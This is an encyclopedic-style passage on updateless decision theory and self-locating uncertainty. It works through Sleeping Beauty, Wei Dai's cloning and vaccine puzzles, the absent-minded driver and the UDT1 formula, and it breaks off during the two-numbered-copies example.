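# Updateless decision theory and uncertainty about which observer you are

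## Being unsure who, where or when you are

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice that began with a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. An updateless agent picks a complete plan, covering every observation it might make, and judges the plan by the beliefs it held before observing anything. Most theories of choice instead have an agent revise its beliefs after each observation and then pick the act that looks best. The difference matters most when an agent does not know which of several people it is, or which of several moments it is in. Philosophers had been working on such cases for thirty years when Dai wrote, and their puzzles explain much of the appeal of a different method.

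Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when you are, and it can remain even when you know every fact about the world. Suppose a machine copies a woman overnight. In the morning, there are two people with her memories, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2, and the rooms look exactly alike from the inside. Each room contains a full description of the world, including how the machine works, the plan of the building and the fact that the original woman is in Room 1. Each woman can read and believe all of it and still not know which room she is in.

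### Beliefs about oneself

You can be unsure who, where or when you are without having been copied. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, describes a sailor who has a detailed map of the region but no working GPS, and a woman whose watch has fogged over in the shower. The woman knows every time the watch will display, and in what order, but not which one it is displaying now. The answer can matter a great deal. In Nolan (2005), *Selfless Desires*, two amnesiacs, D and E, wake in wards that look the same. Both hear that E will probably recover smoothly and that D has hours of painful surgery ahead. Each hopes not to be D. In some sense they share that hope, but it comes true only for E.

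Perry (1979) gives the best-known case in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the new belief "I am making a mess" made him stop and rearrange the sack.

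Replacing the "I" there with a name or a description leaves his action unexplained. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again, and any description has the same problem. Perry calls words such as "I" and "now" essential indexicals when an explanation of action fails without them. He uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook can agree on every sentence in it and still disagree about where they are.

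Some philosophers deny that there is anything special here. They treat the shopper's case as another instance of an old puzzle, in which a person knows a thing under one description but fails to recognise it under another. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) clarified his earlier claim and stood by it. The dispute matters little for decision theory, since on either view the woman in the room has to act without knowing which room it is.

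Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives an extreme example of two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so learning one means ruling out worlds. The gods have already ruled out every world but their own, so the knowledge they lack cannot be knowledge of a proposition.

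A god who knows which world he is in may still not know which of its two mountains he is on. Lewis uses this to answer the objection that each god is only unsure which of two worlds is his, where the second world is exactly like the first in every quality but the gods have changed places. His answer seems right, and it means that adding more possible worlds will not turn indexical uncertainty into the ordinary kind.

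Centred worlds can represent this uncertainty because they are finer units than possible worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and time, standing for "I am this one, now". Lewis credits the device to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had asked what a cat wants when it runs from a dog towards a roof. If a world contains two similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws, we can't say whether this is the outcome the cat wants until we mark one of them. Likewise, the gods' world is a single possible world with two centres, and so is the world of the woman and her copy.

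### The standard recipe for choice

The usual account of rational choice starts from a prior: a probability P(w) for each way w that the world might be, held before any evidence comes in. When the agent learns some evidence E, it conditions on it. That is, it drops every world in which E is false and scales up the others until they again sum to 1:

P(w | E) = P(w) / P(E), for each world w in which E is true.

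It then gives every available act a an expected utility, where U(a, w) measures how good the result is by the agent's own lights if it does a in world w:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | E) × U(a, w), summed over all worlds w.

The agent performs the act with the highest total. An agent that proceeds in this order, evidence first and choice second, is updateful.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) values it by what it is evidence for. The two can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause, as when the woman's choice in one room is good evidence of what her copy is choosing in the other.

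Lewis thought that the recipe would change very little if the agent did not know which individual it was. The agent assigns a probability and a utility to each centred world (w, i) instead of each world, and calculates the sums as before. His example, borrowed from an earlier paper by Perry, is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has read enough to know that he is one of two such amnesiacs. One is on an upper floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is on a lower floor of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up.

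Lewis counts eight cases, since Lingens may be either man and each man may go up or down. These cases involve only four sorts of world, because both men exist in all of them. If both go down, the outcome is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener. These two cases occur in the same world, so telling them apart takes a list of centred worlds rather than a list of worlds. Let p be his probability of being at Stanford, and count getting out as 1 and staying lost as 0. Going down then has an expected utility of p and going up has 1 − p, so he should go down if p is more than one half.

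The number p is a self-locating probability, which is the probability a person gives to being a particular observer, or at a particular time, within a world. Descriptions of the two libraries, however detailed, do not determine it. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) proposed setting such probabilities by a principle of indifference. If two positions in the same world are indistinguishable to whoever occupies them, a rational person gives them equal probability. A villain who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him should therefore think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and the woman in our example should give each room a probability of one half.

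Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, disputes this by imagining infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers. Under indifference, each duplicate must give every serial number the same probability, which can only be zero. But each is certain of having some number, so the zeros would have to add up to 1, contrary to the usual rule for adding the probabilities of a countable list of alternatives. Weatherson grants that this isn't a knockdown argument, since some probability theorists reject the rule anyway, and the problem does not arise with two rooms. His second objection, that indifference confuses uncertainty with risk, does apply to the two rooms. Having no idea which room you are in is different from knowing that the chances are even.

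### Sleeping Beauty

Indifference covers positions within one world. The problem is harder when the agent is also unsure which world she is in, and the number of positions she might occupy differs between worlds. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Game theorists had already studied similar problems involving players with imperfect memory, and Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, had given the Sleeping Beauty problem its name.

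Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this beforehand. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

The argument for 1/2 starts from Sunday, when her probability for heads was 1/2 because the coin is fair. She knew then that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking and has no reason to change her mind.

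The short argument for 1/3 relies on frequencies. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings will follow heads, so on any waking she should assign heads a probability of 1/3.

Elga also gives a more careful argument that does not rely on repeating the experiment. Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2).

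1. Suppose she learns that the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2, which belong to the same world and feel exactly the same, so she should give them equal probability. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).
2. Suppose that she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers could just as well wake her on Monday first and toss the coin afterwards, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. Her probability for heads is then her probability that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, and that is 1/2. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).
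3. All three are therefore equal, and as they sum to 1 each of them is 1/3.

Oddly, as Elga points out, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and her memory is still intact at the first waking. She can even foresee the change on Sunday. Elga explains that on Sunday the time had no bearing on how the coin landed, but when she wakes, for all she knows, it may be Tuesday, and Tuesday would mean tails. Contrary to what Lewis had thought, then, centred worlds do affect decision theory, because they raise a new question about how beliefs should change over time.

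Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply, but his view also has an odd consequence. If heads has probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. When she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and the probability of heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. She would then think a fair coin was twice as likely to land heads as tails, even though it may not have been tossed yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but they have to give up ordinary conditioning on facts about what day it is.

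The dispute continues, although Ackermans (2026) says in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that thirders hold most of the published positions. Ackermans adds an argument against Lewis's answer in which Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin landed. While dreaming, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her probability for heads stays at 1/2, but that half now includes "heads and Tuesday". The researchers then wake her, which rules out "heads and Tuesday". If she gave probability x to "heads and Monday", her new probability for heads is x / (x + 1/2). This is less than 1/2 whenever x is, and it is 1/3 if she had thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin. A follower of Lewis can object that the original Beauty has no dreams, or does not reason in them. Ackermans replies that this means giving up the view that evidence alone settles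 what a person may believe. The argument has less force against double halfers, because some of them already reject the kind of conditioning it uses.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the answer depends on whether real norms tie a person's beliefs today to her beliefs yesterday. If they do, 1/2 is more plausible, and if they don't, 1/3 follows. This arguably explains why neither side has won. It also fits the arguments above, since the case for 1/2 starts from what Beauty believed on Sunday and Elga's proof is about how her beliefs on waking should fit together.

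### Two general assumptions

Each answer to the puzzle has a general principle behind it. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class, meaning the observers one counts as relevantly like oneself; taking Beauty's wakings in the experiment as the class, it yields 1/2. The self-indication assumption (SIA), as Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) formulates it, is that one should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers who might exist, for all one knows; it yields 1/3. (Older texts can confuse here. GreaterWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption*, a reference page, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name SIA for something slightly different, and called the present principle SSA and SIA combined.)

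If N(w) is the number of wakings in world w, SSA keeps each world's prior probability P(w) and divides it equally among the wakings in that world, so each gets P(w) / N(w). SIA instead weights every waking by the full P(w), so a world's probability becomes proportional to P(w) × N(w). For Beauty, SIA therefore gives heads a probability of (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2), which is 1/3. The same calculations apply in the incubator variant, where the coin decides how many people to create rather than how often to wake one person, so copying and forgetting raise the same problem.

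Both assumptions have problems. SSA needs a reference class, and the choice of class can change the answer. If Beauty also counts many waking moments outside the experiment, her probability for heads moves from 1/2 towards 1/3. Neal (2006) describes the wider difficulty in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. SIA makes one's own existence evidence that there are many observers. This has apparently absurd results in the case of the "presumptuous philosopher", who becomes nearly certain of the more populous of two cosmological theories without waiting for an experiment. But without SIA, it is hard to refute the "doomsday argument", in which our early place in the sequence of human births is evidence that the sequence will probably end fairly soon.

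All of these proposals are attempts to answer the question "which one am I?", but someone who wakes in such a position could also ask "what should everyone in my position do?". Suppose there are three lost amnesiacs, two at Stanford and one at Widener, who have read the same books and reason in the same way, so they will all make the same decision. Two will get out if they all go down, but only one will if they all go up. An amnesiac who wants as many of them as possible to get out can therefore tell that he should go down without first working out how likely he is to be at Stanford. An agent using UDT asks the second question, and Dai argued that such an agent doesn't need self-locating probabilities at all.

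## How copying and forgetting upset expected utility

UDT grew out of questions about copying people. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai names ten problems that led him to the theory. Sleeping Beauty comes first and indexical uncertainty second, while Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual test cases for rival theories of choice, come last. He has since said that his original reason for thinking in this direction was anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer. The first link in the list leads to a question about copying that he wrote in 1997. He explains that he was wondering how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied, and that he had no interest in AI at the time.

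### A question about clones

Dai sent the question to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts about future technology, on 20 September 1997, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. A volunteer takes a sleeping pill and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact duplicate of her while she sleeps, and the two women wake in separate, identical rooms. If it lands tails, she wakes alone. The experimenter asks everyone who wakes how likely it is that she is a clone, and how likely it is that the coin landed heads. He then tells the original that she is not a clone and asks her about the coin again. Dai saw two sets of answers that might be correct.

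| Question | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a clone? | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did the coin land heads? | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| You are not a clone. Did the coin land heads? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This is the Sleeping Beauty dispute with heads and tails exchanged, and it predates Elga's paper by three years. Set A matches Lewis's position, and set B matches the thirder position.

The replies, all titled *Re: copying related probability question*, were divided in the same way. Yudkowsky (1997), who later founded the forum LessWrong, chose set A because the volunteer learns nothing about the coin by waking. The volunteer gives 1/2 to being uncloned, 1/4 to being an original with a clone and 1/4 to being the clone. If she then learns that she is not the clone, the other two possibilities stay in a ratio of two to one, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. The cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) imagined that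 everyone who leaves the experiment goes through it again, and counted what each person would have seen in her own history. For a run of six tosses with three heads, he got averages of 1/4, 1/2 and 49/160 (about 0.31), which is close to set A.

Dai preferred set B, and he doubted that frequencies could settle the matter. If the experimenter killed every clone at the end of each run, this would completely change the long-run counts, but it should not change anyone's beliefs on waking. Dai (1997) instead argues from the position of the original after she learns that she is not a clone. For her, heads means only that there is a duplicate in some other room. She should keep her probability for heads at 1/2, just as she would if heads had meant that someone boiled a glass of water elsewhere.

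The rest of the argument takes the same steps as Elga's later proof. If the coin landed heads, the volunteer is equally likely to be the original or the clone, so each of the three possibilities has probability 1/3 and heads has probability 2/3.

Dai admitted that this looks odd, since the volunteer says 1/2 before she goes to sleep and 2/3 when she wakes. But set A also gives an odd result if the copying is slightly defective, so that the original can tell she isn't a clone. She will then go to sleep saying 1/2 and wake up saying 1/3.

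The next day Dai (1997) added a betting argument. An original who thinks the probability of heads is 1/3 should consider it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. Only the original is offered this bet, and she is offered it whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the experimenter makes 75 cents from her on average. The argument is persuasive for the third question because exactly one person answers it, whereas the number of people betting on the other two questions depends on the coin. Bostrom (1997) pointed out that clones may or may not care equally about money that goes to other clones, so we can't necessarily infer a clone's probabilities from the bets she accepts.

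### Two copies and a stereo

In June 2002 Dai announced on two mailing lists that the self-sampling assumption was incorrect. He took this back about two weeks later. Dai (2002) explained that his mistake was forgetting to apply game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

His example has two copies of one person, each of whom must choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy he is. One copy's choice decides whether the person wins a good television (option 1) or a worse one (option 2). The other copy's choice decides whether he wins a stereo (option 1) or a good television (option 2). If he could have only one prize, he would most want the good television and least want the stereo, but he would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions.

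Suppose he values the good television at 5, the worse one at 4 and the stereo at 3, each on its own. If a copy thinks only about the prize his own choice decides, and gives each position a probability of 1/2, he values option 2 at 4.5 and option 1 at 4. Both copies therefore choose option 2, and their reward is two televisions.

Each copy does better by considering what the other will do. If he expects the other to choose option 1, choosing it as well gives a good television and a stereo for certain. Choosing option 2 would give either the worse television and a stereo or two good televisions, and he likes both of these outcomes less. Neither copy can gain by switching on his own, so both choosing option 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing option 2 might also be an equilibrium, depending on the exact values, but the copies can agree beforehand on the better one.

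Dai had earlier suggested a simpler method, in which each copy thinks of himself as both copies. In 2002 he gave this up as a general rule because of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two amnesiacs. Each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who thought of himself as both men would cooperate, and Dai found this counter-intuitive when the two have different interests.

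### The axiom of independence

Dai later put the difficulty in more general terms, arguing in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that indexical uncertainty conflicts with one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility.

For outcomes A, B and C, pA + (1 − p)C denotes a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axiom of independence requires you to rank pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C in the same order as A and B, for any C and any p above zero. Giving both options the same chance of C should not change which one you prefer.

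This is plausible when p is the probability that a world is actual. Suppose a friend is going to toss a coin. On tails he will give you an umbrella, and on heads he will give you either an umbrella or a raincoat, whichever you choose now. It would be silly to choose the raincoat so as to have one of each, since the coin can't land both ways. What you would get on tails shouldn't affect what you choose for heads. The standard expected utility calculation relies on this, because it evaluates an act in each world separately and then adds up the results.

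Someone who breaks the rule can also lose money. Suppose she prefers the raincoat when she considers the whole gamble, but prefers the umbrella once the coin has landed heads. If her prize for heads is the umbrella, a trader could charge her a small fee before the toss to switch it to the raincoat, then charge her again after heads to switch it back, leaving her with the original umbrella and two fees poorer. This only works because she stops caring about tails when the coin lands heads.

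But p might instead be the probability of being in one of two rooms that both exist in the same world, as it is for the woman and her copy. If the two women are going to share a house and the other one is getting an umbrella, the woman has a good reason to take the raincoat. The other room would still exist after she learned which one she was in, so she would not want to change back, and the trader could not charge her twice.

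Dai distinguished two ways in which places in a world can interact. If they interact physically, a choice has no fixed result at a given place. If they interact in the agent's preferences, the result at a given place has no fixed value.

A commenter on his post gave an example of physical interaction. Button X pays $100 with probability p every time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but stops paying after it has paid once. You press one of the buttons, forget doing so, and then choose a button to press again. Either time, you don't know whether it is your first press or your second. Nothing distinguishes the two occasions, so you will choose the same button both times.

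A single press of Y looks better than a single press of X for any p above zero. Over both presses, however, X brings in $200p on average and Y brings in $150 × (2p − p²), so X is better when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, X is worth $180 and Y is worth $148.50.

The commenter noted that the axiom holds if we use the true chance that a press of Y pays out, which is p × (1 − p/2). But this chance depends on which button you press on the other occasion, so you can't value the two presses separately and then combine them.

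### The vaccine game

In Dai's own example, a machine copies a woman in her sleep, and she and her clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives her vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Both women want at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works, so they should press C to get one of each.

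Suppose that each vaccine works with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If both women press A, they both receive vaccine A, and the chance of success is 0.5. The same is true of B. If both press C, they fail only if neither vaccine works, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Expected utility theory requires us to specify the consequences of each button at each location. One option is to use local consequences, such as "I receive vaccine A". Let u(A) and u(B) be the utilities of receiving each vaccine, and let p be the woman's probability of being the original. Pressing A is then worth u(A), pressing B is worth u(B) and pressing C is worth

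p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

This is an average of the values of the other two buttons, and an average of two numbers can't be higher than both. So no choice of utilities or value of p will make C the best button.

The reason is that "I receive vaccine A" has no utility by itself. If the other woman has received vaccine A, then receiving it too leaves the chance of success at 0.5, while receiving B raises it to 0.75. If the other woman has received B, it is the other way round. Dai showed a questioner how this violates the axiom by putting first A and then B in the place of C:

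- pB + (1 − p)A is better than pA + (1 − p)A
- pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B

In the first line the clone receives vaccine A, so it is better for the original to receive B. In the second line the clone receives B, so it is better for the original to receive A. But by the axiom, if it is better for the original to receive a given vaccine in one line, it should also be better in the other.

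The other option is to use global consequences, such as "we both receive vaccine A". Now the utilities make sense, but they are the same whichever woman she is:

- Button A: p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5
- Button C: p × 0.75 + (1 − p) × 0.75 = 0.75

C is better by 0.25 whatever probability the woman assigns to being the original rather than the clone, so her self-locating probability doesn't affect the decision.

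The probability p that a woman is the original re-enters the calculation if we allow the two women to choose differently, as in the television game. If she expects the other woman to press C, then pressing A succeeds with probability 0.75 if she is the original and 0.5 if she is the clone, which averages 0.75p + 0.5(1 − p). This is less than the 0.75 she gets by pressing C, unless she is certain of being the original, in which case A and C have the same effect for her. So p never gives her a reason to abandon C.

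Dai concluded that the "probability of being at a location" would need some practical meaning in an extended decision theory. Until it had one, he thought, it was not completely clear what people arguing over Sleeping Beauty were disagreeing about.

### Objections to the argument

One commenter turned the vaccine game into an ordinary experiment. Two subjects sit in separate rooms with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins $100 if they choose different numbers. Obviously both should press the last button, and the commenter wondered what was interesting about that. Dai replied that the puzzle had vanished because game theory accounts for how the players' choices interact, whereas the usual treatment of indexical uncertainty gives each location a probability and maximises expected utility as if the locations were separate worlds. His point, he added, was that nobody needs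 the probability of being in Room 1 to solve the new version.

Another commenter replied that the probabilities just happened to cancel in this game, which seems right. Lewis's amnesiac in the library did need to know how likely he was to be at Stanford, because he wanted to get out himself and neither man's escape affected the other's. The vaccine game proves only that expected utility can't always be calculated one location at a time.

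Several people objected that a complete description of the world would include which person you are, leaving no indexical uncertainty. Lewis's two gods are a counterexample if the description is of a possible world. With centred worlds, the woman can say that she might be the original or the clone, but the value of her vaccine still depends on what the other woman receives.

The objection that amnesia causes the problem is weaker. A commenter asked for an example in which each player exists only once and nobody forgets anything. The two-button game depends on forgetting, although others pointed out in reply that two people could play it together if neither knew who was going first. Nobody forgets anything in the vaccine game, where copying alone puts two people in the same state of mind.

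The most serious objection is that Dai described the outcomes badly. Years later, a commenter pointed out that button C does not give an even gamble between the results of A and B. If both women press A, both receive vaccine A, and likewise for B. Pressing C never produces either result, so preferring C to both A and B doesn't violate independence.

Dai largely agreed. For an evidential decision theorist, pressing C is strong evidence that the other woman is pressing it too, so the consequences of pressing C include the other woman receiving the other vaccine. He thought that in 2009 he had been assuming causal decision theory without questioning it. Under that theory, as he understood it, the woman considers only what her own press causes, and C gives her an even chance of each vaccine. He therefore suggested that this half of his post was more of an argument against causal decision theory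 than against independence, but that the half about physical interaction might still work. Neither of them was sure how a causal decision theorist should treat the other woman's choice.

This probably saves the axiom in the vaccine game, but it doesn't make the self-locating probability useful. On the corrected description, C gives a probability p that I receive A and she receives B, and a probability 1 − p of the reverse. The two outcomes are equally good, so the value of p makes no difference.

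Dai still describes UDT as partly the result of asking what happens without the independence axiom, but people disagree about whether the theory violates that axiom. An agent might violate it when choosing single acts but satisfy it when ranking whole plans. Such an agent still maximises expected utility, but over whole plans rather than for each act considered alone.

### The absent-minded driver

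The self-locating probability does not cancel in a problem that economists had been discussing since the 1990s. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second junction, which is worth 4 to him. If he turns off at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

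If he can't randomize, he has only two plans, since he must do the same thing at both junctions. Always turning off is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he decides to continue. When he reaches a junction, he knows that this plan takes him through both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Turning off now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2, or 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But a driver who turns off would have done so at the first junction, so he must be there now and ought to continue. This returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning applies again without ever settling on a choice.

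Chance helps him. Let p be the probability that he continues at each junction, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². In the bar, the expected payoff of the plan is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 1.25.

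He sets off with that plan and reaches a junction. Call his probability of being at the first one α. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so out of every five visits to a junction, three are to the first. This makes α equal to 3/5. If he now reconsiders p, a natural calculation of his expected payoff is

α × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3p).

The first bracket is the plan's expected payoff from the first junction, and the second is its expected payoff from the second junction, where he gets 4 for turning off and 1 for continuing. The whole expression is largest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at p = 0 if this is negative. With α = 3/5, this gives p = 1/3. He thinks changing his plan will raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he follows the new plan at every junction, his average payoff per trip will be 1 rather than 4/3.

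If the driver keeps repeating the calculation, his probability of continuing, p, settles at 4/9 instead of returning to the value he planned in the bar. For example, if p is 1/3, he should think that he is at the first junction with probability 3/4, and his best p then becomes 1/2. In general, each old value of p leads to a new one of 2/3 − p/2. Calculated from the bar, the expected payoff of continuing with probability 4/9 is only about 1.19.

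Changing how the driver sets α doesn't help either. Someone who follows Lewis on Sleeping Beauty might work out the probability of each trip, then divide it equally among the junctions on that trip. Under the original plan, this gives the first junction a probability of 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3), or 2/3. The recalculated p is then 5/12, which still differs from the original plan's 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the formula agrees with the original plan only if α is 1, meaning that the driver is certain he has not passed a junction yet, and they find such a belief unreasonable.

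The driver has learned nothing about the world. He knew in the bar that he was certain to reach a junction, and he still wants to go home as much as he did then. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two plausible principles of rationality. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't check it again unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff given his present beliefs.

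What has changed is the unit he is counting. In the bar, he weighs possible trips, and each one counts once. On the road he weighs visits to junctions, so a trip that passes both counts twice. He also treats α as fixed while he varies p, although α depends on p. In the comments on Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), one reader removed this mistake by letting α be 1/(1 + p), and the driver's expected payoff became

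(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p).

The best p is now about 0.53, which is closer to 2/3 but still wrong. The numerator is twice the payoff he calculated in the bar, because every trip that earns him anything passes through both junctions. The denominator is the average number of junctions he visits. As the reader explained, the driver makes the decision twice on these trips but receives the payoff only once. Dividing by the number of visits gives him a reason to turn off early that is unrelated to getting home.

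Piccione and Rubinstein say that the driver's memory need not be at fault, since he may picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out which one he is at. They also cite an older interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, who in 1957 treated the decision maker as an organisation whose many agents share its interests and act at different times. An organisation that has to keep its instructions simple may have to give the same instruction to agents in different situations. The absent-minded driver would then be two people following one rule, much like the woman and her clone.

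The economist Itzhak Gilboa thinks the problem is badly formulated. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that a decision problem can and should be set up so that no single sequence of events passes twice through situations the agent can't tell apart, in which case the paradox cannot arise. This is a reasonable demand to make of a model, but someone still has to decide what to do at each junction. If we split the driver into two agents to satisfy Gilboa, each must consider what the other is likely to do. Aumann, Hart and Perry instead argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that a driver who reasons carefully at the junction faces no inconsistency.

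A commenter on Dai's June 2009 post suggested evaluating whole strategies rather than individual actions. Indexical uncertainty would then only limit which strategies are available, since a strategy must give the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Dai published his proposal for UDT about two months later. Under UDT, the driver remembers the answer he worked out in the bar, or works it out again at the junction, and continues with probability 2/3. Dai conceded that he did not find this very satisfying as an account of belief, because the driver never calculates how likely he is to be at the first junction.

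## Choosing one policy from the prior

In the discussion under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong contributor, suggested evaluating whole strategies. He treated indexical uncertainty as the constraint that a strategy must give the same action in any situations the agent can't tell apart.

If the absent-minded driver's junctions were numbered, he could plan to continue at the first and turn off at the second. Because they look the same, he cannot use any strategy that treats them differently, and must choose a single probability of continuing that applies at both. Not knowing where he is affects his decision only by ruling out those strategies.

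Nesov added that an agent who knows a lot about its position can choose a move that suits exactly that position, while one who knows less has to choose a single move for all the positions it might be in. He also thought of one agent's actions at different times as the moves of several agents with the same preferences, which is close to Isbell's picture of the decision maker as an organisation.

### The agent as a subroutine

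Dai published a procedure of this kind in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensations. It must return its decision as another string, Y. The problem is to work out what S should be.

Dai begins with the consequences of S's output inside mathematics. One program can call another, which means running it on some input as one of its own steps and using the output. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X will receive Y. Dai calls the effects on these programs the computational consequences of Y. A program might instead call a different routine that always gives the same output as S, or one that always gives the first bit of S's output. The choice of Y also affects these programs,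 and Dai calls such effects logical consequences.

He then treats the physical world as one more program. It is an extremely long one, and at some point it runs S, perhaps many times. Each run is an instance of the agent. When a machine copies a woman overnight, the world-program calls S twice the next morning, and it supplies the same X both times because the rooms look exactly alike. Whatever S returns for X, both women will do. (How an agent could find the places in a real world where its own algorithm runs is a hard problem in itself.)

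The agent may not know which program its world is, so Dai gives it a list of possible programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Running each program would produce an execution history (E1 for P1, E2 for P2), which is a complete record of what happens in it. The agent's utility function, U, gives a value to each combination of histories. Often, what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, and then a probability for each program and a utility for each history are enough to represent U. Those probabilities are the agent's prior.

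Dai suggests that the list include every mathematical structure by default, following the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that all such structures exist physically. This would be a very ambitious prior, but the examples below need only one or two short programs.

An agent can't usually prove what each of its possible outputs would lead to. Dai therefore supposes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates the likely results. He leaves open how this would work, and he describes maximising expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder until someone finds the right method. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out this first version, which Dai later named UDT1:

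EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all combinations of histories E.

M(X, Y, E) is the mathematical intuition's probability that the world-programs would have the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each possible Y, the agent multiplies M(X, Y, E) by the utility of E and sums the results over every E. It returns the Y with the highest total.

In Lewis's version of expected utility, centred worlds represent "I am here". Each term includes the probability that the agent is individual i in world w, given what the agent knows. McAllister's formula has no such term. A history E describes a whole world without marking anyone in it as the agent. M uses the input X only in a condition about what the algorithm would return whenever it received X, and the agent does not treat X as evidence that some of the worlds are false. If X includes something that differs between the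 rooms, such as a number on the door, S can respond to it. Otherwise the two women are two calls of S(X), and the formula contains no probability of being in Room 1.

In the vaccine game, the woman's probability of being the original never appears in the calculation, so it doesn't have to cancel out. The television game is also simpler, because the copies no longer have to agree beforehand when there is more than one equilibrium, as they did in Dai's *SSA and game theory* (2002). An agent using UDT1 knows that both copies receive the same input and will choose the same option, so it returns option 1, which gives the better pair of prizes.

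### Two numbered copies

Six months later Dai found a case that UDT1 gets wrong. It involves Omega, an honest being in many of these thought experiments who is very good at predicting people. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and lets each copy see its own number. Each must then choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

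The copies have different inputs here, so S can give them different outputs. But UDT1 considers only the input it has received. On input 1, it compares returning A with returning B, and for this it needs to know what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). Dai tried both possibilities:

- Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies will match whatever happens, and they get nothing.
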